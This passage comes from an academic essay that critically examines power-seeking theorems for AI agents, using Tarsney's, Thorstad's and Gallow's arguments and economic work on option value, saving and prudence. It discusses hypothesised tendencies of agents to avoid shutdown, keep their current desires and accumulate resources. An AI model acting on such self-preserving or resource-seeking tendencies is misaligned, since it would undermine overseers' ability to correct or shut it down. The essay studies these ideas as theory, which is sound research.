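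Tarsney suggests that survival usually falls under one of these two relations. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. Money or computing power might fall under interiority if it helped with every goal. He admits that both examples are idealised and that real agents will rarely face options related in these ways, because most choices rule something out.

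The permuted relations apply more widely. Suppose one branch gives a fixed lottery, with an 80 per cent chance of prize a and 10 per cent each for b and c. The other branch lets the agent choose any lottery in which b has at least 70 per cent. If we swap a and b, the fixed lottery becomes one well inside the larger menu. Every agent that likes b at least as much as a therefore takes the larger menu. An agent that wants only a takes the fixed lottery. But an agent that likes a slightly better than b, and c far better than either, takes the larger menu, which offers up to a 30 per cent chance of c. Such agents bring the share of agents that take the larger menu above half.

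Permuted inclusion does not guarantee this extra share, as Tarsney shows with the following choice.

| Option | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping a and b turns the upper lottery into the lower left one, so the lower branch contains a copy of the upper branch plus another lottery. But c has the same probability in every lottery, so only the ranking of a and b matters. Agents that prefer a choose the upper branch, agents that prefer b choose the lower one, and both kinds are equally likely. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have chosen the lower branch without it. It still raises the lower branch's average value. If the prizes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in random order, the lower branch is worth 2.11 on average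 and the upper one 2.

Tarsney's definitions allow any relabelling, which is too broad. The menus X, Y and Z in the section on POWER are a counterexample. Rotating the three labels turns X into Y, so by his definition X and Y give equal power, and agents should be equally likely to choose either. But with rewards of 10, 1 and 0, Y beats X in four of the six orders. His argument for the permuted relations works only if applying the relabelling twice restores the original labels, as swapping a and b does. Turner and colleagues allow only relabellings of this kind. With the same restriction, the last two rows of the first table are correct.

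### Why no ranking covers every pair

All four relations leave some pairs of menus unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict the choices of his random agents. In the three-outcome case, he compares two menus. In one, the agent chooses an outcome to rule out, and the other two get a probability of 50 per cent each. In the other, it chooses an outcome to raise to 60 per cent, and the other two get 20 per cent each.

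| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An easily pleased agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and removing that outcome guarantees this. A hard-to-please agent wants to make the one good outcome as likely as possible. Which outcome has which utility doesn't matter, because both menus are symmetric across the three outcomes.

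A distribution that favours no outcome can put nearly all its probability on agents very close to the easily pleased type, almost all of whom remove an outcome, or on agents very close to the hard-to-please type, almost all of whom boost one. A complete ranking must rank one of the menus at least as high as the other, so it is wrong for one of these distributions. Likewise, every member of the easily pleased agent's orbit favours removing an outcome, while every member of the hard-to-please agent's orbit favours boosting one.

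For other agents, the choice depends on the middle outcome. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, removing is better when the middle one has utility above 1/3. With independent uniform utilities, this is true of two thirds of agents. We can therefore predict the choice if we know the distribution, but that requires already knowing what agents tend to want.

Tarsney considers one natural measure of power as a candidate for a complete ranking. It is the average, over all possible events (sets of outcomes), of the highest probability the agent can give each event. In the example, removing scores 0.69 and boosting scores 0.65. But if most agents are hard to please, most will choose the menu with the lower score. POWER has the same limitation, since it ranks all menus only once we have chosen a distribution. Gaps in the ranking matter less for agents that could gain near-absolute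 power, because few alternatives can match it.

### Ranking menus by counting items

Economists who study freedom of choice have considered a much simpler measure, the number of items on a menu. Whether it is sensible depends on why we are ranking menus. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) discusses a person who prefers x to y. If the person will choose an item themselves, Kreps's theory applies, whether or not their tastes might change. If a random device will choose instead, {x} is better than {x, y}. If we are comparing only how much freedom of choice each menu offers, we might rank {x} and {y} equally, even though the person prefers x.

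Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, take up the question of freedom. They want to measure freedom for its own sake, whatever use the person makes of it, and they propose three axioms:

- All menus with only one item offer the same freedom.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- If we add the same new item to two menus, or remove the same item from both, their ranking stays the same.

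These axioms imply that menus must be ranked by how many items they contain. The first axiom ranks {a} and {c} equally, so adding b to both means that {a, b} and {b, c} rank equally. Likewise, {b} and {d} rank equally, so adding c to both means that {b, c} and {c, d} rank equally. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} rank equally, although they have no items in common. The same steps work for menus of any length. The second axiom ranks {a, b} above {a}, and adding c to both ranks {a, b, c} above {a, c}, so longer menus rank higher. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle of counting items "naive".

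To find out which axiom is responsible, Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens them in turn. If two items need only offer at least as much freedom as one, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If, in addition, the third axiom covers only adding items and not removing them, we may count items up to some limit and ignore the rest. All these rankings still treat menus of the same length as equal, so the axiom responsible is the one that treats all single items alike. Foster accepts it where we know nothing about the items, but sees little reason to keep it once we know what the person prefers.

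Calculating POWER with an exchangeable distribution assumes the same ignorance about which outcomes are better. For example, if the values 3, 2 and 1 are randomly assigned to three prizes, ranking menus of sure prizes by the average value of their best prize gives the same order as ranking them by the number of prizes. Foster points out that a formula like Kreps's can reduce to counting options if all preference orders are possible and equally likely.

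### What a duplicate adds

Suppose a traveller can take a train or a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus to the same route. By the counting rule, {red bus, blue bus} offers as much freedom as {train, red bus}. The usual objection is that a near-identical option adds little or no freedom.

The objection conflicts with two of the axioms. The second axiom requires a choice between two buses to offer more freedom than one bus, but it may not. The third requires adding the red bus to have the same effect on {train} as on {blue bus}, but it gives the train passenger a new way to travel and the bus passenger only another colour.

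In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed a ranking that accounts for how similar the items are. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that it is the only ranking that satisfies three axioms. One axiom still requires all menus with a single item to rank equally, and the other two refer to similarity.

Kreps's formula can handle duplicates without any measure of similarity, because an item that never beats the rest of the menu adds no value. If the traveller considers having both the red bus and the blue bus no better than having either one alone, every taste in Kreps's construction values the two buses equally, so the second bus adds nothing to any menu that contains the first.

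Under the formula, an item can also add nothing even if it is quite different from the rest. Foster describes Kamala, a Bollywood fan who on some nights wants dance scenes and no fights, and on other nights the reverse. Whatever her mood, a menu of the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting is better for her than a menu of two films in between. Adding an in-between film to the better menu gives her nothing, because she wouldn't choose it in either mood. Foster therefore counts everything that a menu matches or beats under each possible taste, instead of the items on the menu. This ranks menus by their best item if only one taste is possible, and becomes the count that Pattanaik and Xu derived if every taste is possible.

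Counting over permutations can't ignore duplicates in this way. If a traveller values the train at 1 and either bus at 0, the orbit of those values has three members.

| Value of train | Value of red bus | Value of blue bus | Better menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | {train} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | {red bus, blue bus} |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | {red bus, blue bus} |

The buses win two to one only because we counted two travellers who care a great deal about bus colour. If no such travellers exist, the second and third rows describe nobody. Relabelling moves values between items regardless of what the items are, so unless all the values are the same, it always produces some tastes that value duplicates differently.

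We could merge the two buses into one state before counting, so that the buses and the train would count as one state each. But we have to know which differences the agent cares about to decide which states to merge, and counting was meant to let us do without that knowledge.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the problem of duplicates to object to the power-seeking theorems. In the eight-state environment, he replaces the terminal state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two dream states in one step, or stay where it is, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each dream state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

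A Dreamland with just three states is enough to reverse the theorems' conclusion. The state where the agent enters can stand in for the right hall, and the other two for R1 and R2, so Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do on the right, and more. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going right, at every discount rate. A bigger Dreamland is even more attractive. Suppose it has 96 states, rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent cares about average reward. There are then a hundred states, including the four rooms on the left and right, and the best one has a 96 per cent chance of being in Dreamland.

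Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers can easily make them harmless by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dreams are much the same and value them alike, Dreamland is no more attractive than a single shutdown state. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and we can't infer from shutdown being only one state that the agent will avoid it. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer.

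It is the better answer, as the orbits show. An agent that values only playing chess in R2, and is indifferent between all the dreams, will go right. Its reward function has an orbit of 103 members, one for each state, and 96 of them put the reward on a particular dream. The count is correct, but nearly all the agents in it prefer one kind of sheep-counting to another.

The same doubt applies to states outside Dreamland. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might favour immediate death in Pac-Man, but this treats every later "game over" screen as a separate outcome. Two screens that differ only in the position of one ghost can then have completely different rewards. A defender of the theorems could reply that the world outside a switched-off computer contains most of the things goals are about, so its states differ in ways that matter to agents. This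 is plausible, but the theorems make no such assumption about goals.

Plain inclusion avoids the difficulty because it doesn't depend on how many states there are. If an agent that stays switched on could still bring about everything that would follow from shutdown, staying on is at least as good for every goal, however finely we divide the states. But in the Dreamland environment, the agent can't reach the dreams from the left or right side, so neither menu contains the other and we can't use inclusion to compare them.

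### Desires drawn at random

Gallow studies an imagined superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. The values Sia assigns to the different ways the world could turn out are independent, and their probability distributions are symmetric around the same mean. For some results, Gallow also assumes that these distributions are normal and identical.

Sia may care about which choices it makes as well as what they lead to. Reaching prize a by two different routes can therefore count as two outcomes with unrelated values, whereas merging duplicates would count them as one. Inclusion then can't rank the two branches, because branches that share no outcomes can't contain each other's lotteries.

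Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. A bias appears when many plans share a first step. In a game that Gallow calls Take or Wait, Sia sees a new prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits for the next. Only one plan takes the first prize, and all the others begin by waiting. With ten prizes, Sia has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day, because Sia's favourite prize is equally likely to be any of the ten. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, random desires favour choices that allow more choices later.

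The same mechanism creates a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it a third outcome, which is choosing a with the new desires. If the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three, just as the menu {b, c} contained the best option in four of the six orderings.

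Random desires also create a bias against leaving things to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages many independent values, so it is rarely very high or very low. If the values follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. A coin toss between two results therefore has 0.71 times the spread of an act with a guaranteed result. If Sia can choose between two acts with guaranteed results and one coin toss, all with different results, each guaranteed act is best about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. Spreading the third act over more results lowers its share further, but never below 25 per cent, because an act of average value is still best whenever both of the others are worse than average.

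Neither bias amounts to a desire for survival. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option at once, while many begin with roulette, so Sia is much more likely to play. Roulette counts as allowing more choices later even though Sia might not survive to make them.

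In a game of at most two rounds, Sia plays about 64 per cent of the time if each way the game can go has its own independent, normally distributed value. This is slightly less than the two thirds we would get if all three plans had certain results, because roulette leaves more to chance. The figure also depends on treating survival after no rounds, one round and two rounds as unrelated outcomes. If Sia cares only about whether it is alive at the end, the share falls to half, because it then plays only if it would rather die.

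Similarity also underlies a disagreement about technology. A reader of the draft that Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, almost all the best plans could begin by improving technology. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Gallow had said that power-seeking first steps lead to more plans, but that those plans are also less predictable. These two facts create opposing biases, and he did not know which was stronger.

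The reader then described a case without either bias. The world consists of a thousand numbers, which the agent edits over a million steps. Each edit changes one number by 0.01, or by 0.1 once the agent has improved its technology. Nothing happens by chance, and the agent always has the same number of actions available. The reader still expects most agents to improve their technology first, but concedes that this depends somewhat on how we sample their desires.

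What counts as having more options depends on whether similar states have similar values. If all values are independent, as Gallow assumes, only the number of reachable states matters, not how far away they are. But if states that differ by 0.01 are worth almost the same, an agent restricted to small edits is choosing largely among near-duplicates, and an agent that can make edits ten times as large has a better chance of finding something it values highly.

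## Learning, irreversibility and prudence

The more the values of different outcomes vary, the more an agent gains by being able to choose among them. Economists have found that more uncertainty often doesn't make people give up more today for a larger menu of options, even though it raises the value of a menu.

### Spreading out beliefs

Suppose item b is worth 2 for certain in one case, and 0 or 4 with equal probability in another. Its average value is 2 in both cases, but it is more uncertain in the second. Items c and d are always worth 2 and 3, respectively, and the person learns b's value before choosing.

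| Value of b | {b} | {b, c} | {b, c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |

The uncertainty makes no difference to the menu {b}, because a person with only that option has to take b whatever it is worth. A person with a longer menu takes b when it is worth 4 and something else when it is worth 0.

The same is true of POWER. The value of a single policy is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so plotting it against the reward of one state gives a straight line. The best attainable value follows whichever policy's line is highest, so its graph can bend only upwards, which makes it convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is never less than the function's value at the average input. So if we spread out our beliefs about the rewards and keep their averages fixed, a state's POWER never falls, and it stays the same if the state offers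 only one lottery.

Extra uncertainty can still make an additional option less useful. In the table, adding d to {b, c} is worth 1 when b is certain but only 0.5 when b is uncertain, because the person no longer needs d if b turns out to be worth 4. Extra uncertainty can also reverse the ranking of two menus. Suppose items e and f are each worth 2.5 for certain. The menu {e, f} is then better than {b, c} if b is certain, and worse if b is uncertain. If e were uncertain instead of b, and worth either 0.5 or 4.5, {e, f} would be worth 3.5 and its lead would grow. More uncertainty is guaranteed to favour a menu only when the alternative offers no choice. Krishna and Sadowski characterise a greater preference for flexibility by this kind of spreading, which they call a "dilation of beliefs".

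The power-seeking theorems apply even to a single known reward function and don't include a time at which the agent learns its goal. More uncertainty about the rewards can therefore raise POWER without changing what agents do. Suppose the independent uniform rewards in the eight-state environment range from −1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. R1's POWER then rises from 2/3 to 1, while the terminal state's stays at 1/2. R1's advantage over the terminal state triples, but each action is optimal as often as before, because stretching and shifting all the rewards in the same way doesn't change which policy is best.

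### Waiting for news

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to wait if it will learn something useful before its next choice. It may learn about its own tastes or, as Cheung and Wang note, about the world. Environmental economists studied the value of learning about the world in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when to develop land that nobody can restore afterwards.

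Suppose developed land will yield 6 next year. Preserved land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and the planner will find out which at the start of that year. A planner who waits can preserve the land if it is worth 10 and develop it if it is worth 0, which gives an average of 8. Developing now gives 6 next year, plus whatever the development earns this year.

| Gain from developing a year early | Develop now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning |
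|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Waiting is better if developing early would add 1, but not if it would add 3. A planner who expected to learn nothing would develop now in both cases.

The difference between the last two columns is the quasi-option value, the extra value of avoiding an irreversible choice when information will arrive later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the average of the best outcomes minus the best average outcome, which here is 8 − 6 = 2. By Jensen's inequality, it is never negative. It doesn't require the planner to be risk-averse, unlike an older theory of "option value" that depends on risk aversion and can give a negative answer. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts had used average benefits in their calculations, which leaves out the value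 of learning.

The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn as the conditions for a quasi-option value. If the planner could restore the land at no cost, for example, they would have no reason to wait. Developing now and then choosing next year would give 9 on average, including the 1 that early development adds.

The information also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the planner learns about the land only from a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the survey favours preservation, preserving is worth 8 on average. Otherwise the planner develops and gets 6. Waiting is now worth only 7, the same as developing early when that adds 1. A survey that is right 60 per cent of the time has no value, because even after a favourable result, preserving is worth no more than developing.

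The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck value something slightly different, a firm's right to postpone an investment. They compare it to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The right to postpone is worth the difference in value between the firm's best plans with and without it. Fisher argues that this is equivalent to the quasi-option value, but his derivation cancels terms that don't always cancel. In the land example, the right to postpone is worth 8 − 7 = 1 if early development adds 1, and nothing if it adds 3, because the planner then wouldn't use it. The quasi-option value is 2 in both cases. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if one preserves the land, from Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which is the net value of preserving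 it when one expects to learn.

The planner waits because of uncertainty about the land rather than the goal, much as an agent with a fixed goal might keep an umbrella in case of rain. A Markov decision process can represent the news as a random transition to one of two states. But the power-seeking theorems compare options within one environment, so they don't show how more accurate news would affect an agent's choice, a question economists asked next.

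### Better information

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) studied an agent who makes one decision, receives a signal about the future, and then makes another decision. He kept the agent's initial uncertainty fixed and asked how a more informative signal would change the first decision. He counted one signal as more informative than another if anyone using it would do at least as well as with the other.

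For an all-or-nothing decision like the one about the land, a better signal can raise the value of waiting, but it cannot help someone who has already made the irreversible choice. So if waiting was best with the worse signal, it is still best with the better one.

Most decisions are about how much to commit. Let x be the size of the first decision, such as the area of farmland that a planner leaves unpaved, and let J(x, p) be the best average value the agent can get from the second decision on, given x and the agent's beliefs p after the signal. J is convex in p, so a better signal never makes the agent worse off. But the agent chooses x by weighing the value of a little more of it, so the signal's effect on x depends on the slope of J with respect to x. Epstein proved that if this slope is convex in p at the original choice, a more informative signal raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.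 If the slope is concave, the signal lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged. If it is neither, the direction depends on the details of the signal.

In Epstein's main example, the planner can turn farmland into highways now or later, but can't turn highways back into farms. An extra acre of farmland is useful later only if the planner would then want to keep it. Its value is therefore the larger of zero and a weighted average of what it would add in each possible future. This value is convex in the planner's beliefs, so a planner who expects better information later paves less now. Better information makes no difference if it only helps the planner distinguish between reports that would all lead to more paving.

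A producer who can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later is in a similar position, because orders can't be cancelled. Better information about future prices leads the producer to order fewer machines at first.

But better information can also lead a firm to commit more. Suppose a firm must buy its machines before it receives a signal about the price of its product, and hires workers afterwards. In Epstein's analysis, a firm expecting a more informative signal buys fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, since it can adjust its workforce instead. If workers are a poor substitute, the firm may buy more machines, because workers hired after good news are more productive with more equipment.

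### Saving as a choice of menu

Saving is the most familiar way to keep options open. Someone with 100 who spends 30 today instead of 40 can afford everything tomorrow that they could have afforded otherwise, and more. The larger menu contains the smaller one without any relabelling, but choosing it means consuming 10 less today.

A saver has to choose again in every period, so Krishna and Sadowski use menus in which each item consists of some consumption now and another menu for the next period. *Subjective Information Choice Processes* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) shows how to build such menus step by step. A one-period menu offers only consumption, a two-period menu offers consumption and a one-period menu, and so on without end. In Krishna and Sadowski's model, people also experience taste shocks, temporary changes in how much they value consumption. Their choices among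 these menus are enough to identify their discount factor and their beliefs about future tastes.

Learning about future tastes before spending can be valuable without changing how much a person saves now. Suppose a person divides their wealth between three periods with no interest or discounting. Utility in each period is the logarithm of consumption, but second-period utility has a weight of either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. If they learn the weight only after dividing up their money, they plan for its average of 1 and save two thirds of their wealth in the first period. If they learn it at the start of the second period, they can spend more then if the weight is high. That flexibility is worth about 2.2 per cent of their wealth, but they still save two thirds in the first period.

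This changes with other utility functions. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. When it is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling consumption halves the value of a little extra consumption, and when it is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. The next table gives the share of wealth a person saves in the first period. The last two columns replace the taste shock with an uncertain return, so each unit saved from the second period to the third becomes 0.25 or 4 units with equal probability. "In time" means before the person decides how much to spend in the second period.

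| Relative risk aversion | Taste learned late | Taste learned in time | Return learned late | Return learned in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 66.7% | 68.1% | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.5% | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The last two columns illustrate Epstein's general result about uncertain returns. Better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if it is above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1. Epstein attributes this to two opposing effects. Someone who expects useful information has a reason to save more so that they can use it. But the information also makes their future better, so they have less need to save and can spend more now. The second effect is stronger for people who are reluctant to move consumption from one period to another, and in Epstein's model these are the people with high risk aversion.

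Later work has found more cases in which better information favours the flexible choice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends Epstein's condition to problems in which the benefits in one period depend on what happened in another. The paper confirms that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to substitute consumption over time. But it also shows that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

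Learning earlier is also different from facing more uncertainty. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 saves 62.8 per cent of their wealth if the return is known to be 2.125, the average of 0.25 and 4. If the return is uncertain and they learn it late, they save 71.1 per cent, but if they learn it in time, they save 70.3 per cent. With a relative risk aversion of 1/2, both effects are reversed. Uncertainty lowers saving from 75.8 to 71.9 per cent, and learning in time raises it to 73.8 per cent.

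In Epstein's model, information arrives by itself, but Dillenberger and colleagues let people choose what to learn, and what they learn now can affect what they can learn later. For example, a manager who spends time on one source of information gets better at using it. This can make people reluctant to leave familiar choices even for options that would otherwise be better, so learning can reduce how much people use a large menu.

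Some economists have looked for the demand for flexibility in financial markets. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) connects the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and uses the idea to explain why people hold money. *Preferences with taste shock representations* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2019) argues that if taste shocks cause some of the price volatility, more volatile markets should have a higher liquidity premium, the extra return that investors require on assets that are hard to sell. Kraus and Sagi likewise expect changing tastes to produce more trading and more volatile prices. But other kinds of uncertainty can also make people want assets they can sell quickly, so a high liquidity premium is weak evidence about tastes.

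### Prudence

People may also save because they are unsure of their future income. Hayne Leland studied this precautionary saving in 1968, and in 1990 Miles Kimball gave the name "prudence" to the property of a utility function that produces this saving.

Suppose a person has an income of 1 today and will have either 0.5 or 1.5 tomorrow, with equal probability. They can borrow, and there is no interest or discounting. Tomorrow's income also averages 1, so they would save nothing if that amount were certain.

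With logarithmic utility, a little extra consumption is worth 1 divided by what the person already consumes. If they save nothing, that is 1 today, and 2 or 0.67 tomorrow. The average for tomorrow is 1.33, so they gain by moving some consumption from today to tomorrow. They should keep doing so until a saving of s makes the two values equal:

1/(1 − s) = ½ × 1/(0.5 + s) + ½ × 1/(1.5 + s).

The solution is s = 0.112, so the person saves about 11 per cent of today's income.

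Risk aversion alone does not produce this result. The three utility functions below all represent risk aversion, but they lead to different amounts of saving.

| Utility of consuming c | Value of a little extra today | Average value tomorrow | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| log c | 1 | 1.33 | 0.112 |
| c − c²/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4c − c³/3 | 3 | 2.75 | −0.0625 |

The second and third columns give the values before any saving. With the quadratic function in the second row, the value of extra consumption falls in a straight line as consumption rises. Its higher value in the bad case is therefore exactly offset by its lower value in the good case, and the person saves nothing. In the last row, the value of extra consumption falls faster and faster as consumption rises, and the person borrows against an uncertain income.

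Prudence means that marginal utility is a convex function of consumption, or equivalently that the third derivative of utility is positive. This resembles Epstein's condition, because in both cases the curvature of a marginal value determines whether someone carries more into the future. However, a prudent saver saves to soften a bad outcome, not to keep a choice open, because tomorrow they will spend whatever they have.

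Limits on borrowing can have a similar effect to prudence. If someone with quadratic utility expects to be unable to borrow in a later period, extra wealth is especially useful when that limit binds. This can make the value of wealth convex, just as the ban on turning highways back into farms did, and give them a reason to save.

For an AI agent, prudence would depend on how its reward changes with its resources. An agent that gets the same extra reward from every unit of a resource has no precautionary reason to save, however uncertain its supply, unless limits like these give it one. It might still accumulate resources because they grow or because it will need them later. But uncertainty alone does not support the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that agents with discount rates close to 1 tend to accumulate resources. An argument from precautionary saving would also have to show that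 most reward functions make such agents prudent, and the theorems place no such restriction on reward functions.

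## What options cost

In the power-seeking theorems, an agent gives up nothing for its menu of options, whereas the saver in the previous section had to give up consumption to get a larger one. Most real options require some sacrifice, and the theorems leave out at least five kinds.

| Cost | What keeps it out of the theorems |
|---|---|
| Price of acquiring options | Relabelling moves the price to other states, so no cost is common to all goals |
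| Consumption given up to hold options | Relabelling again, and average reward also ignores any sacrifice that ends |
| Delay | A copy must match in timing, or else the agent maximises average reward, which makes delay free |
| Risk and opposition | Relabelling makes failure as attractive as success, and the environment contains no opponents who act on goals of their own |
| Lower efficiency at each task | A copy must offer the same probabilities, so a menu of inferior versions doesn't count |

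### Paying for a larger menu

In the three-prize example, the menu {a} is free and worth 2 on average. A fee of 0.8 brought the average net value of {b, c} below 2, although four of the six agents would still pay it. The next table varies the fee.

| Fee for {b, c} | Average value after the fee | Orders in which {b, c} is still better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.8 | 1.87 | 4 of 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 | 2 of 6 |
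| 2.5 | 0.17 | None |

Once the fee passes 0.67, {b, c} is worth less on average than {a}. The number of agents who prefer {b, c} doesn't change until the fee reaches 1, the gap between the best prize and the second best. With prizes worth 10, 9 and 0, that gap is still 1, but the average gain from the larger menu is 3.33. After a fee of 2, {b, c} is worth 7.67 on average and {a} is worth 6.33, yet just two of the six agents would pay. So a majority of agents may be willing to pay a fee that exceeds the average gain, or refuse one that is below it.

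Options may also be sold individually. Suppose each has an independent value, uniform between 0 and 1, which the buyer learns only after making all the purchases. The best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the nth option adds 1/(n(n + 1)). At a price of 0.01 each, the ninth option adds 0.0111 and the tenth adds only 0.0091, so the best number to buy is 9, for an average net gain of 0.81. Buying 99 would cost 0.99, which equals the average value of the best option and leaves no net gain. If the price fell to 0.0001, the best number would rise to 99.

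These sums are for a buyer who doesn't yet know which option is best. An agent that knows its goal would pay 0.01 for the option it wants, and would buy others only if the seller bundled them or if it needed several to carry out one plan.

Adding a toll state with a reward of −0.8 on the way to b and c does not give a Markov decision process a fee that every agent pays, because relabelling can move the −0.8 to another state. Suppose the agent collects each reward once and ignores delay. The four rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and the toll state has the −0.8 in only six of them. In the other 18, it has a reward of 1, 2 or 3, so passing through it is a bonus. The larger menu is better in 18 of the 24 arrangements, worse in two and equally good in four.

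A shared cost survives relabelling only if it is part of the dynamics, meaning that incurring it changes what the agent can do next. Suppose there are three rooms on the left and four on the right, and the gate on the right uses up fuel that the agent needs to reach two of the four, so only two remain reachable there. With independent uniform rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, the share of reward functions that favour the left rises from three sevenths to three fifths. The theorems apply here because the cost is now a loss of options, but they now imply that most reward functions favour the left, the side without the gate.

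### Waiting and going without

When b and c are available only after a step that gives no reward, waiting for them is better than taking a if the larger of the two, multiplied by the discount rate γ, exceeds a. If all three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that a is below any given number in that range equals that number. The larger of b and c averages 2/3, so waiting is best for a share 2γ/3 of reward functions, which is a majority only if γ is above 3/4.

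With n options and a delay of k steps, the share is γᵏ × n/(n + 1). The next table gives the discount rate above which waiting is optimal for most reward functions.

| Delay | Two options against one | Nine options against one | Any number against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.75 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| 10 steps | 0.972 | 0.943 | 0.933 |
| 100 steps | 0.9971 | 0.9941 | 0.9931 |

Extra options do little to compensate for a long delay. If an agent has a discount rate of 0.99, waiting 100 steps is optimal for at most 37 per cent of reward functions, however many options it would have at the end. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with discount rates close to 1 tend to accumulate resources, but how close the rate has to be depends on how long the accumulation takes. For any rate below 1, some delays are too long.

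For some goals, delay is itself a loss. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop technology would make the delivery later.

An agent may also have to give up rewards during a delay. Suppose it gets nothing while it saves, but each step of saving adds 1 to the reward it can collect on every later step. With a discount rate of 0.9, it has no reason to save for more than 9 steps, and with a rate of 0.99, for more than 99. An agent that maximises average reward keeps saving until it reaches the most it can hold, even if that takes a million steps. If there were no limit, saving for longer would always be better, but an agent that never stopped saving would never collect anything. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a finite number of states, which limits how much an agent can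 save.

A penalty that continues forever still lowers average reward. Imagine that an agent can settle in any of nine rooms without penalty, or in any of ten other rooms with a penalty of 0.01 per step. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform, the group of ten contains the best room for 53 per cent of reward functions, but after the penalty it is the better choice for only 48 per cent. Without the penalty, the theorems would cover this choice, since the ten rooms contain a relabelled copy of the nine. Even this small penalty reverses the majority.

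Firms face a running cost of this kind when they keep extra stock in case demand rises. The economist Josef Windsperger counts this extra stock among the costs of adjusting to uncertainty. But a firm that holds too little stock loses sales. The right amount depends on how much demand varies, whereas the majority in the theorems depends only on how many options each side has.

### Risk and opposition

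An agent that tries to get more options may fail. Suppose it can take prize a for certain or try for a choice between b and c. If the attempt fails, the agent stays in a failure state d permanently. The next table gives the share of reward functions for which the attempt is worthwhile, first when the reward for d is always 0, and then when it is random like the rewards for the other states.

| Chance of failure | If failure is worth 0 to every agent | If failure has a random reward |
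|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 50% | 33% | 58% |
| 90% | 7% | 52% |

When failure is worth 0, a 25 per cent risk of failure removes the majority, just as a discount rate of 3/4 did. But if the failure state has a random reward, a majority favours the attempt even when it fails nine times in ten, because an exchangeable distribution makes failure no worse on average than keeping prize a. We therefore can't use this majority to predict whether agents will take a risk that nearly all of them would dislike.

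The theorems do not cover this choice. The attempt does not guarantee any single prize, so its menu contains no relabelled copy of {a}. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their similarity requirement hard to satisfy.

Failure is more likely if somebody is trying to stop the agent. A Markov decision process can represent this opposition as a higher probability of failure, and the opposition may grow with the number of options. Suppose each option an agent tries to acquire adds 2 percentage points to the risk that it loses everything. The options have no other downside, and their values are again uniform. An agent that doesn't yet know the values does best with 6 options, because the extra risk from a seventh outweighs the gain.

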